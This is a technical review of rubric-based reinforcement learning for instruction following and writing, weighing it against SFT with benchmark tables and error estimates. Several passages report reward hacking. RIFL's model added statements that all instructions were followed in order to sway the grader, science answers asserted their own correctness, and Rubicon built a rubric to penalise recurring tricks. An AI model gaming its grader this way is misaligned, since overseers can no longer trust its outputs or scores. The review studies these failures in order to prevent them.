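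SFT probably affected the two models differently because they started with different abilities. A base model often fails to answer at all, so it can learn something from almost any set of requests with direct answers. The instruct model could already answer, so further SFT could help it only where the larger model's answers were better than its own, and could do damage elsewhere. WildChat consists of ordinary conversations, in which people seldom set precise constraints such as an exact number of commas, so a model trained on it may lose some of its skill at following them.

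This risk is lower with RLCF because it trains on pairs of answers that the model wrote itself. DPO also measures each change against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages large changes.

The researchers didn't test this explanation. Poor SFT settings could account for part of the 8.1-point loss on IFEval, and more SFT doesn't always make an instruct model worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, SFT on rubric-filtered answers from GPT-5.1, a much stronger teacher, improved already tuned models on writing and chat. RLCF's SFT arm didn't filter answers by rubric. Training on the larger model's highest-scoring answers, as RuFT does, would have been a fairer comparison.

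### Meta's trained rubric writer and grader

He and colleagues developed a training method alongside AdvancedIF and called it RIFL, for rubric-based instruction-following learning. It uses on-policy RL and starts from Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model than those in the RLCF experiments. The method has four steps:

1. A copy of Maverick learned to write rubrics by SFT on 20,000 to 30,000 prompts with rubrics by human experts. On new prompts, its F1 score against expert rubrics rose from 0.639 to 0.790. This score combines the share of its criteria that experts had also written with the share of the experts' criteria that it found.
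2. Another copy learned to grade. It had SFT on about 5,000 prompts with expert grading, then RL on about 14,000 prompts, in which it earned a reward for agreeing with the experts.
3. The rubric writer produced rubrics for roughly 10,000 further prompts, all written by people.
4. Maverick trained on these prompts with an all-or-nothing reward. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric to prevent gaming. The answer had to be free of artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence had to be complete.

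Training raised the grader's F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728, but this overstates the improvement because a prompt counts as correct only when the grader gets every criterion right. On single criteria, its agreement with experts rose only from 84.6% to 84.8%. The grader mainly got better at noticing unmet criteria, for which its F1 score rose from 0.506 to 0.591. This matters in RL because a model can exploit a grader that overlooks failures.

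| Test | Scored by | Before | After RIFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single requests | o3-mini | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF, longer conversations | o3-mini | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | o3-mini | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| AdvancedIF, average | o3-mini | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge | o3-mini | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | a program | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The 6.7-point gain on AdvancedIF is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. Even if the results before and after training were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points. But each result comes from a single training run, so the size of the gain might change if Meta repeated the training.

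AdvancedIF is also close to RIFL's training data. According to an earlier version of the paper by He and colleagues, Surge AI supplied the training prompts, the expert rubrics, the expert grading and the benchmark. Maverick may partly have learned how one company's writers phrase their requests and what they expect. Using o3-mini as a separate judge doesn't guard against this.

The gain on MultiChallenge, a benchmark from other researchers, is much less certain. It amounts to about eight of 273 conversations, or about 3 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 4 points, again assuming independence. Maverick's IFEval score was already near the maximum and barely changed.

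RIFL did not train an SFT version of Maverick for comparison; it used SFT only for the rubric writer and the grader. The 6.7-point gain therefore includes the effects of expert prompts, a rubric writer trained on expert data, and extra training. A RuFT comparison could have used the same grader to pick Maverick's best answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then fine-tuned Maverick on them.

### All-or-nothing rewards and partial credit

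He et al. also trained Maverick with the share of criteria met as the reward, and with an equal mix of that share and the all-or-nothing reward.

| Reward | Single requests | Longer conversations | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
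| Equal mix | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

They conclude that a stricter reward works better and that the mix falls in between. But the mix's reported average doesn't match its three category scores, which average 52.8, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. If the scores are right, the mix comes last.

The other results are also more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Partial credit produced the best score on longer conversations, 8 points above the all-or-nothing reward, but lowered the score on single requests to 10.9 points below its starting value. The all-or-nothing reward leads partial credit by 58.1 to 53.6 when every category counts equally, but only by 57.3 to 55.3 when every dialogue counts equally. The all-or-nothing reward also has the advantage of matching AdvancedIF's scoring rule.

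*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training, also gives a positive reward only to answers that meet every criterion. Surge AI instead uses the share of criteria met as the reward. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) argues that both rules are flawed as training rewards because a single number for the whole answer is either too sparse or too ambiguous.

The better choice probably depends on how often the model already succeeds. Suppose it writes eight answers to a prompt and each has a 50% chance of meeting every criterion. All eight will get the same all-or-nothing reward less than 1% of the time, so the model can nearly always learn from the differences between them. If the chance is 5%, all eight fail about 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Maverick passed about half of AdvancedIF before training, so an all-or-nothing reward was practical, but it often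 wouldn't be for a weak model with long rubrics.

### Answers that argue with the grader

In early RIFL runs, Maverick added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. Wang et al. saw the same kind of claim in their experiments, where science answers included statements that they were correct. He et al. say that the trained grader reduced the problem and that the two extra criteria fully solved it. They give one example for each change but don't report how often the claims appeared.

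The example for the extra criteria is a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without those criteria, the trained model followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, then revised the second joke and began reprinting the whole set. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped.

In the example comparing the two graders, Maverick had to write an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party, with exactly five exclamation marks allowed. After RL with the untrained grader, it ended the invitation with a discussion of how many exclamation marks it had used, followed by repeated rewrites. After RL with the trained grader, it wrote a clean invitation but used ten exclamation marks, twice the limit.

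### Nine more perfect answers out of 81

The *Autorubric* run from earlier is a similar small test, again without an SFT arm. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 of AdvancedIF's single requests and tested it on the other 81. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, at a total cost of about $12. Perfect answers rose from 21 to 30, while the mean length fell from 1,097 to 733 tokens, so padding can't explain the gain.

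Chance might. The share of perfect answers rose by 11.1 points, from 25.9% to 37.0%. For two independent sets of 81 prompts, the standard error of that difference is:

√(0.259 × 0.741 / 81 + 0.370 × 0.630 / 81) ≈ 0.072

This is about 5.9 prompts, so a 95% interval for the gain would run from a loss of two or three prompts to a gain of about 20.

Both versions of the model answered the same prompts, which allows a more precise test. The result depends on how many prompts went from a perfect answer to an imperfect one, which can't be worked out from the totals of 21 and 30. If none did, there were nine improvements and no losses, which would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. If five did, there were 14 improvements and five losses, and the figure is about 6%. The gain passes the usual 5% threshold only if no more than four prompts got worse.

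These calculations also don't account for *Autorubric* reporting the best of ten saved versions of the model. Longer training lowered the mean score on the 81 prompts to 0.629 by step 45, well below the untrained model's 0.756. Answers to the training prompts also became longer again, averaging 1,452 tokens in the last pass through the data.

The gain was smaller when both models wrote new answers to the 81 prompts and a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded them. It rated 25 answers as perfect before training and 26 after. The mean score rose by 0.023, which could easily be chance. Because both the answers and the judge had changed, it's unclear which of them made the gain smaller.

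*Autorubric* also ran IFEval, which doesn't use a judge. Scores held steady or rose on eight of the nine types of instruction, with punctuation up 4.5 points, but the overall gain wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.28).

### A data vendor's result

Surge AI reports a larger gain from less data. It trained Qwen3-4B, in reasoning mode, on 900 of the 1,000 prompts in the ComplexConstraints dataset and held out the other 100 for testing. Scores rose by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge. According to *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), experts wrote between 10 and 40 criteria for each prompt. Many of the constraints require some reasoning, such as a rule that nobody with a religious dietary restriction may be assigned to prepare pork.

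All the training prompts were single requests, yet some of the largest gains were in conversations. The score for remembering earlier instructions rose by 22.1 points. In one test, the user first asks for answers of at most three sentences, then eight turns later asks for a full guide to photographing the Milky Way. The untrained model wrote five sentences in all four attempts, and the trained model wrote three each time. A program could check these sentence counts, but this is a single example that Surge AI selected.

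The comparison has no SFT arm and no code-checked benchmark, and the result favours the kind of data that Surge AI sells. Surge AI calls AdvancedIF an external benchmark, although the company helped build it. Surge AI warns in its own report that a held-out set with the same authors and templates as the training data can't show whether a model has only learned that data's patterns. The same objection applies to AdvancedIF, though less strongly.

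The MultiChallenge result is therefore the more useful one. A gain of 10.1 points is about 28 conversations, which is too many to dismiss as noise. It is also more than three times RIFL's gain on that test, but the two models differ so much that this is only weak evidence about whose rubrics are better. Surge AI calls its comparison with RIFL suggestive rather than controlled.

### Gains that a program can confirm

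For models already post-trained, rubrics graded mainly by a language model haven't produced a convincing gain on IFEval. With RLCF, the model passed about 12 more prompts under loose scoring and one more under strict scoring. RIFL gained 0.1 points, and *Autorubric*'s gain could be due to chance. Starting from the base model, RLCF beat SFT by 5.3 points, a larger difference but still less than twice its standard error.

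RubricHub reported much larger gains from RL after SFT. Its 14-billion-parameter model improved by 12.6 points on IFEval and 30 points on IFBench, but programs checked many of the criteria in that training. A rubric reward can also be checked entirely by code, as in part of *Rufus-Air*, which uses 14,000 prompts with a Python function to check each criterion.

Whether a model or a program checks the criteria plausibly matters, because language models are bad at judging exact properties of a text, such as whether a letter appears at least three times. The RLCF researchers added programs to check criteria for this reason. When a model checks, an answer with one comma too many may earn the same reward as a correct one, in which case training can't teach the difference. The party invitation with ten exclamation marks fits this explanation.

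The gains on judge-graded tests may still be real, because those tests cover skills that IFEval leaves out, such as remembering an instruction from eight turns earlier or working out who can't prepare pork. A model could improve at these without getting better at counting words. RIFL also had almost no room to improve on IFEval. Results on IFBench would help to separate these explanations, but the RLCF, RIFL and *Autorubric* experiments report IFEval but not IFBench.

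Training on code-checked constraints can also make a model neglect the request itself, as in the experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern. Its training prompts ask for a document on a given topic with a given outline, and each constraint applies only to certain sections. Programs check some requirements and a judge model checks others, including whether the document fulfills its main purpose. *LIFT* reports much less reward hacking with this training set than with the one by Pyatkin and colleagues.

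*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) measures reward hacking by having a judge compare whole answers to IFBench prompts, in addition to the program's checks. If the verdict changes when the two answers swap places, the comparison counts as a tie. For AdvancedIF, it reports both the share of answers that meet every criterion and the share of criteria met, so readers can see how much of a gain comes from counting only answers that meet them all.

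Model-judged criteria may help keep training focused on answering the request. RLCF and RIFL both rewarded answering the request as well as obeying its constraints, and both slightly raised Arena-Hard scores. Neither experiment tested a matching run with only program-checked criteria on Arena-Hard, so this benefit remains a reasonable guess.

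## Does rubric RL make models write better?

Rubric RL usually raises scores on writing tests, and in three studies from 2026 people also rated the trained models above the starting models. None of these studies had people compare RL models with SFT models. In *Writer-R1*, the only one of the three that tested SFT separately, RL accounted for about a quarter of the gain.

### What a writing rubric leaves out

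When a request bans commas or sets a word limit, most of the rubric can be taken from the request itself. A rubric for a story is harder to write because it is easier to list what a story should contain than to say what makes it good. For example, a lifeless story could get full marks on the lighthouse rubric.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* trained copies of Qwen3-4B to write stories, rewarding each copy on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. Over 200 steps, the stories kept improving on the chosen criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

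Longer rubrics can also fail by rewarding coverage. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta, a different team from the one behind RubricHub, studied this in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 were both writers and judges, and each judge saw every pair in both orders.

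Without rubrics, judges preferred the model's section to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. With rubrics generated from GPT-5.6's instructions, the model's section scored higher every time. These rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section had to convey, so a replacement that summarized the whole paper scored well, while the human author lost marks for details left out on purpose. RubricHub's long writing rubrics could easily have the same bias.

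The sample was probably small. The two percentages equal 33 and 44 out of 52, and the team developed its rubrics on 52 examples from 13 papers. If the judges saw the same set, the lower figure isn't clearly different from an even split. Concluding that the judges were wrong also means assuming that the published section is better.

### What RL adds after SFT

*Writer-R1* has the most direct comparison with SFT. Qwen3-32B rewrote about 6,000 writing requests into 19,000 new ones and wrote a rubric for each. It also wrote five answers to each of 15,000 of these requests, and the SFT stage trained Qwen3-4B on the answer with the highest rubric score. This stage is both RuFT and distillation from a larger model. The RL stage sampled eight new answers to each of the remaining 4,000 or so requests and used Qwen3-32B as the grader.

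The trained model's prompt also includes the rubric during training and testing. A second small model, trained to write rubrics, generates one for each new prompt.

*Writer-R1* compared two ways of building the rubrics. In direct generation, Qwen3-32B writes the whole rubric in one call. In inductive generation, the model first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that the request calls for, then merges them into five to eight and describes what an answer at each score level looks like. The descriptions for quality of argument, for example, might distinguish evidence that is only relevant from evidence that supports the conclusion.

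The table gives WritingBench scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with two of the six domains.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Overall | Academic and engineering | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| SFT without rubrics in the request | 0.725 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| SFT, direct rubrics | 0.719 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| SFT then RL, direct rubrics | 0.766 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| SFT, inductive rubrics | 0.816 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
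| SFT then RL, inductive rubrics | 0.863 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Scores were 0.097 higher with inductive rubrics than with direct ones, both after SFT and after RL. RL added 0.047 with either kind, so the way Qwen3-32B built the rubrics affected scores about twice as much as RL did. SFT alone with inductive rubrics scored higher than SFT and RL with direct ones.

After RL with direct rubrics, the academic and engineering score fell from 0.78 to 0.74. Literature and art gained the most from RL with both kinds of rubric, by 0.13 and 0.07. In the RubricHub experiment, however, RL after SFT improved creative writing the least. The two experiments used different tests and judges, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

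Better rubrics changed the choice of SFT answers, the reward and the text the model read during the test, so the 0.097 gain doesn't only measure what the model learned. The text read during the test may matter a lot. In a separate experiment, untrained models received feedback based on generated rubrics and could revise their drafts up to four times. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rose from 0.796 when answering directly to 0.864 with this feedback. The ablation has no run in which untrained Qwen3-4B reads the rubric, so it doesn't show how much of the gain required training. WritingBench also scores each answer on criteria specific to the request, so a good rubric partly reveals the scoring criteria to the model.

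RL's 0.047, too, may partly reflect new data, because the RL stage added about 4,000 new requests and no branch used them for more SFT instead.

Results were less consistent on a second benchmark, HelloBench, judged by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The finished 4-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 0.641 to 0.700, but its score for summaries fell from 0.736 to 0.685.

### Training creative and strict tasks together

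In an earlier project, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues ran into a conflict between writing and other skills. Their August 2025 paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, described Rubicon, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B trained with rubric RL. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models, but used only about 5,000 training examples. Adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains, so they tested each set before using it.

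When Huang and colleagues trained a model on strict constraints and creative tasks together, overall performance often fell. They call this a "seesaw effect" and suspect that the two kinds of task conflict. They worked around it by training in two stages, though they don't claim that this is a definitive solution. The first stage covers instruction following, with rewards from programs and fixed rubrics. The second covers creative and social tasks, using reference answers and rubrics for individual prompts.

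Early runs also produced reward hacking. The team examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, grouped the recurring tricks into a separate rubric, and added it to the later stages. If an answer fails a criterion of this kind, the reward system can cancel its rewards on all the other criteria.

Rubicon gained 4.1 points on Creative Writing v3, reaching 81.9, and 4.5 points on WritingBench, reaching 80.1. Its average gain over seven tests was 5.2 points. That average includes a 13-point rise on Judgemark, which measures how well a model judges writing, and the other six tests gained 3.9 points on average. Its IFEval score fell by 1.85 points, or about ten prompts, although its scores on two other instruction-following tests rose. The main results compare Rubicon with its starting model and with DeepSeek-V3, so they can't show whether SFT would have done as well.

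Huang and colleagues also say that rubrics can remove an "AI-like" tone. One of their rubrics describes a plain narrative style, with short sentences, concrete details, restrained emotion and no lecturing. Their example is a response to a question about when the writer felt most alive. It is titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back", and its first sentence describes an alpine wind that stops whispering. Many readers would find this ornate, and the model made up the memory it recounts. The example shows that a rubric can change a model's style, but it is weak evidence that the new style is plainer.

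### Comparing stories instead of scoring them

*Rubric Curriculum RL*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, changes how the rubric produces a reward. Its method, RcRL, uses no stronger model, so its gains can't come from a teacher's knowledge. It starts from the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B and works as follows:

1. The model writes eight stories for a prompt.
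2. A frozen copy of the same model compares every pair of stories on one criterion at a time. A story's score on that criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.
3. Training begins with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13.
4. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

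From the second criterion onwards, the reward is:

reward = ½ × (win share on the newest criterion) + ½ × (average win share on the older criteria)

This design makes it harder for training to stall. With ordinary rubric scores, every story can end up near full marks, leaving GRPO almost no score differences to learn from. Win shares always average one half within a group, so some stories score above others unless they all tie. Adding criteria also changes what is rewarded before the model has spent long exploiting any one criterion. But if all eight stories share a fault, comparing them can't expose it.

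The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's. The middle column gives results for ordinary rubric RL with a fixed rubric.

| Test and judge | Fixed rubric | RcRL |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3, GPT-5.2 | 61.1% | 69.3% |
| Creative Writing v3, Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| Creative Writing v3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9% | 65.4% |
| FictionBench, GPT-5.2 | 57.5% | 73.9% |
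| Human comparison, three annotators | not reported | 70.5% |

RcRL beat the fixed rubric with every model judge. Most of the improvement on FictionBench came from comparing stories in pairs. Pairwise judging with all the criteria from the start reached 69.6%, while adding criteria one by one but scoring each story separately reached 55.7%.

However, the results vary across training runs and scoring methods. *Rubric Curriculum RL* repeated the training with the 13 criteria in three random orders, and the win rate on Creative Writing v3 ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred RcRL's stories to the starting model's in most direct comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower rubric score (40.0 compared with 40.8).

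The trained model won 40.0% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B on FictionBench, up from 12.1% before training. The judge still preferred the stories by Qwen3-8B, which is twice the trained model's size.

The results tables don't compare RL with SFT, although the paper describes most of what that comparison would need. Before any training, Qwen3-4B could pick out the better of its own stories. When it wrote several and chose one, GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. Fine-tuning the model on the stories it chose would be rejection sampling with the same judge and no outside help. If that improved its writing about as much as RL did, RL would not be necessary for those gains.

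### Rubrics learned from expert prose

Meta's researchers tried to fix the rubrics. They assume that good published writing should outscore a model's attempt at the same passage, so their method needs no new human ratings. A language model writes rubrics from a set of instructions. A second model examines cases where those rubrics score machine text above the expert's original, then revises the instructions to correct this. The revisions must address real differences in quality, and a length limit keeps the instructions from just growing into a longer checklist.

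On five papers held out from this process, the expert's average score started 4.2 points below the model's and ended as much as 2.8 points above it. The new rubrics reward choosing what belongs in a section and leaving out the rest. They also seem to track quality to some extent, since human authors outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on well-written papers but by only 0.37 on poorly written ones.

Li, Jin and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with rubric RL on 2,244 paper sections, using a much larger Qwen model as the grader. After the first round, they learned a second set of rubrics designed to find faults in the trained model, and trained on both sets. They used a third set only for testing. GPT-5.6 scored the results, with the human originals fixed at 10.

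| Rubrics | Before training | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 8.1 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| Second set | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Third set, for testing only | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

Round one raised the model's score on the rubrics used in training but left its score on the third set, the fairest measure of progress here, unchanged. It also introduced new faults, which showed up on the second set. Round two removed those faults and raised the score on the third set by 1.2 points, which put the model level with Claude Opus 5.5.

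The gains on other kinds of writing varied widely. On continuing stories by published authors, the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 after one round, above every frontier model in the comparison, but the test used the same kind of rubrics as the training. On sections of Wikipedia articles, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li, Jin and colleagues partly blame the training grader. When they had Qwen3.5-27B judge with the learned story rubrics, it still ranked machine text above the human originals.

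These results fall well short of what Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed when he announced the work in September 2026. He said "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). "Slop" is a common name for fluent but poor machine prose.

The experiment also lacks an SFT arm, which would have been easy to add because every training example came with the expert's own text, and the model could have been fine-tuned on those texts. Without that arm, the experiment can't separate the benefit of RL from the benefit of having thousands of passages of good human writing.

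### What human readers compared

| Study | Readers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Writer-R1*, 4B | four experts | starting model and finished model | mean score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 |
| *Writer-R1*, 8B | four experts | starting model and finished model | mean score rose from 0.592 to 0.741 |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | three professional annotators | 500 pairs of stories | preferred RcRL in 70.5% |
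| Li, Jin and colleagues, papers | the researchers | 18 pairs of sections | preferred the trained model 16 to 2 |
| Li, Jin and colleagues, stories | apparently the researchers | 20 pairs of continuations | preferred the trained model 19 to 1 |

The RcRL study is the strongest of these. All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with about 38% if they had voted independently at the same overall rate, so they evidently shared some idea of which stories were better. Their overall preference was also close to GPT-5.2's, which suggests that the gain didn't just reflect that judge's biases. However, "professional annotators" may not be writers or editors, and the starting model was a weak baseline.

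Experts in *Writer-R1* scored anonymised answers using the same criteria as the model judges. Their scores were lower than those of WritingBench's critic model but showed nearly the same improvement, which for the smaller model was 0.162 by the experts' scores and 0.182 by the critic's. The experts' ratings therefore support the model judges' scores on those criteria, but they don't show which answers the experts would rather have read.

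Meta's 38 judgments are too lopsided to be due to chance. The readers didn't know which model wrote each text, but they knew what the training was meant to change. They say that, for papers, the untrained model tended to squeeze the whole paper into each section, which the new rubrics penalise. A reader who knows this could often guess which section came from the trained model. The researchers call both studies small and preliminary.

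All five comparisons are between a finished model and the one it started from, so they can't show whether people would notice what RL adds to SFT. This matters because SFT alone did well on writing in the original RubricHub experiment and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The missing evidence is a blind test in which professional writers compare stories from an SFT model with stories from the same model after RL, without a list of criteria.

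### Does the writing become more alike?

Readers who compare stories one pair at a time can't notice that a model keeps writing the same story. A model could win most of its comparisons by reusing one plot and a few images, and still be a poor tool for anyone who wants several ideas.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* measured a related quantity, entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy fell to 73% of its starting value with a fixed rubric, but only to 93% with RcRL. A score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6 with the fixed rubric and fell to 7.5 with RcRL. Some stories from the fixed-rubric model also contained stray symbols mid-sentence, which the grader evidently did not penalize.

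Rewarding variety directly had mixed results. *Rubric Curriculum RL* gave a bonus to stories whose internal representations differed from those of the other stories in their group. The win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9% to 60.0%, although the score on another story-writing test rose slightly.

Meta's story model drifted in ways that its rubric score didn't reflect. The table gives averages for the human originals and three versions of the model. The last version also had a reward, calculated by a program, for matching the human text on features such as sentence length.

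| Feature | Human | Before training | Rubric RL | Rubric RL with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Rubric RL doubled the average sentence length, taking it from somewhat too short to far too long. The program brought most of these features back towards the human figures. It cut the average sentence from 27 words to 20, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The range of vocabulary fell slightly in both runs.

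None of these figures directly measures how similar a model's stories are to one another. A model could keep its entropy high and avoid repeated phrases, yet still end every story with the same reconciliation. A direct test would be to have the SFT and RL versions of a model each write twenty stories for the same prompt, and to count how often plots, names and endings recur.

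## How large are the gains on chat benchmarks, and do other rewards match them?

Studies of rubric training report Arena-Hard gains of 1.6 to 69.2 points. Much of this spread comes from differences in the starting model, the version of the test and the strength of the teacher. Ordinary reward models, which give an answer one overall score without a rubric, also produce large gains. In the closest comparison, an ordinary reward model raised a chat model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 9.4 points, and four rubric rewards raised it by 6.2 to 13.1 points.

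Three of those four rewards come from overlapping groups of researchers. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained Rubric-RM, a rubric-based reward model, in *OpenRubrics*. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed it with Rubric-ARM in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) also followed it, with two versions of Rubric-ARROW, which they tested in *RUBRIC-ARROW*. A separate team, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), worked on improving the rubrics themselves in *Rubrics on Trial*.

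### Why the gains differ so much

The table gives Arena-Hard scores before and after training. For the first version of the test, these are raw scores, without style control.

| Study | Starting model | Training | Reward | Version | Judge | Before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub | Qwen3-14B base | SFT, then RL | rubric, gpt-oss-120B as grader | V2 | not named | 5.2, 74.4 | 69.2 |
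| RubricHub | the same model after SFT | RL | the same | V2 | not named | 34.9, 74.4 | 39.5 |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen3-14B instruct | RL | the same | V2 | official set-up | 21.1, 49.9 | 28.9 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-8B instruct | RL | rubric, Doubao-mini as grader | V2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1, 24.8 | 5.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B instruct | DPO | Rubric-RM | first | official set-up | 51.3, 52.9 | 1.6 |
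| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B instruct | repeated DPO | Rubric-ARM | first | official set-up | 51.3, 58.8 | 7.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B instruct | repeated DPO | Rubric-ARROW | first | presumably official | 51.3, 57.5 | 6.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B instruct | RL | rubric, GPT-4.1-mini as grader | apparently first | GPT-4.1 | 51.9, 58.6 | 6.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | RL | the same | apparently first | GPT-4.1 | 73.0, 76.1 | 3.1 |

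RubricHub measures its 69.2-point gain from a base model, and SFT on GPT-5.1's answers accounted for 29.7 of those points. Every other row starts from a model that could already answer requests.

Similar models also get very different scores on the two versions of Arena-Hard. GPT-4 scores exactly 50.0 in Liu and colleagues' results, which shows that it is the baseline and that they used the first version. Yang and colleagues' scores fit that version too. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.0 before training, whereas Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter instruct model scored between 7.9 and 20.6 on V2 in the studies described earlier.

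Converting win rates to odds adjusts for the models' different starting points. RubricHub's RL stage multiplied the SFT model's odds of winning by 5.4, and rubric RL by Hou and colleagues multiplied the instruct model's odds by 3.7. In the last six rows, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4. The large gains in the RubricHub studies are therefore not just an effect of the win-rate scale.

A stronger teacher may explain these gains. Both studies used gpt-oss-120B to grade answers against rubrics that frontier models had helped to write. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the same collection of rubrics and multiplied the odds by only 1.4, so good rubrics alone evidently don't guarantee a large gain. It also used a different grader and had a shorter run, with 19,200 prompts compared with up to about 50,000 in RubricHub's chat run.

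On-policy training also helps. With Rubric-ARM as the reward, one round of DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 36.2 to 42.5. Repeating DPO on newly written answers raised it to 44.0, and GRPO raised it to 44.8.

Only comparisons within one set-up can show whether one reward is better than another, because the same model can score differently in different studies. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval in Xu and colleagues' study and 29.1 in Yang and colleagues' study. This 7-point gap is as large as many of the reported gains.

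### A chat gain with no rubric

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) tested RL on prompts with reference answers, the kind of dataset usually used for SFT. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer earns a reward for resembling the reference answer. This reward involves no rubric, judge or human preferences.

An embedding model measures the resemblance. It turns a text into a list of numbers, E, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For an answer y and a reference answer y*, the reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

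reward = E(y) · E(y*) / (‖E(y)‖ ‖E(y*)‖)

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. It can't check individual requirements. In the lighthouse story, for example, naming the sender in the last line would probably change the similarity very little. The only other rule was a penalty for answers that repeated long passages.

Wang, Wong and Belkin trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 100,000 examples from each of two datasets, TULU and INFINITY. They describe the starting models as base models, which fits their very low scores. SFT and RLSR used the same prompts and reference answers, so neither had better data, but RLSR used much more compute because it had to generate and score eight answers per prompt.

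The tables show results with the larger, 8-billion-parameter model of the two embedding models. Length is the average length of AlpacaEval answers, apparently in characters. The creative-writing column suggests that the Arena-Hard scores come from V2 and that the style-control column covers the hard prompts.

| INFINITY data | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Length | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Arena-Hard, style control |
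|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 0.2 | 26,514 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 8B, SFT | 14.9 | 3,370 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, RLSR | 10.8 | 1,759 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama 8B, SFT then RLSR | 30.5 | 1,977 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 7B, before training | 9.0 | 7,021 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 21.0 | 2,164 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B, RLSR | 30.4 | 2,269 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT then RLSR | 31.9 | 1,797 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
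| Qwen 32B, before training | 6.0 | 14,293 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 32B, SFT | 37.1 | 1,691 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 32B, RLSR | 42.2 | 2,145 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 32B, SFT then RLSR | 46.5 | 1,742 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

| TULU data | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Length | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Arena-Hard, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 4.1 | 2,205 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 8B, RLSR | 7.2 | 1,118 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
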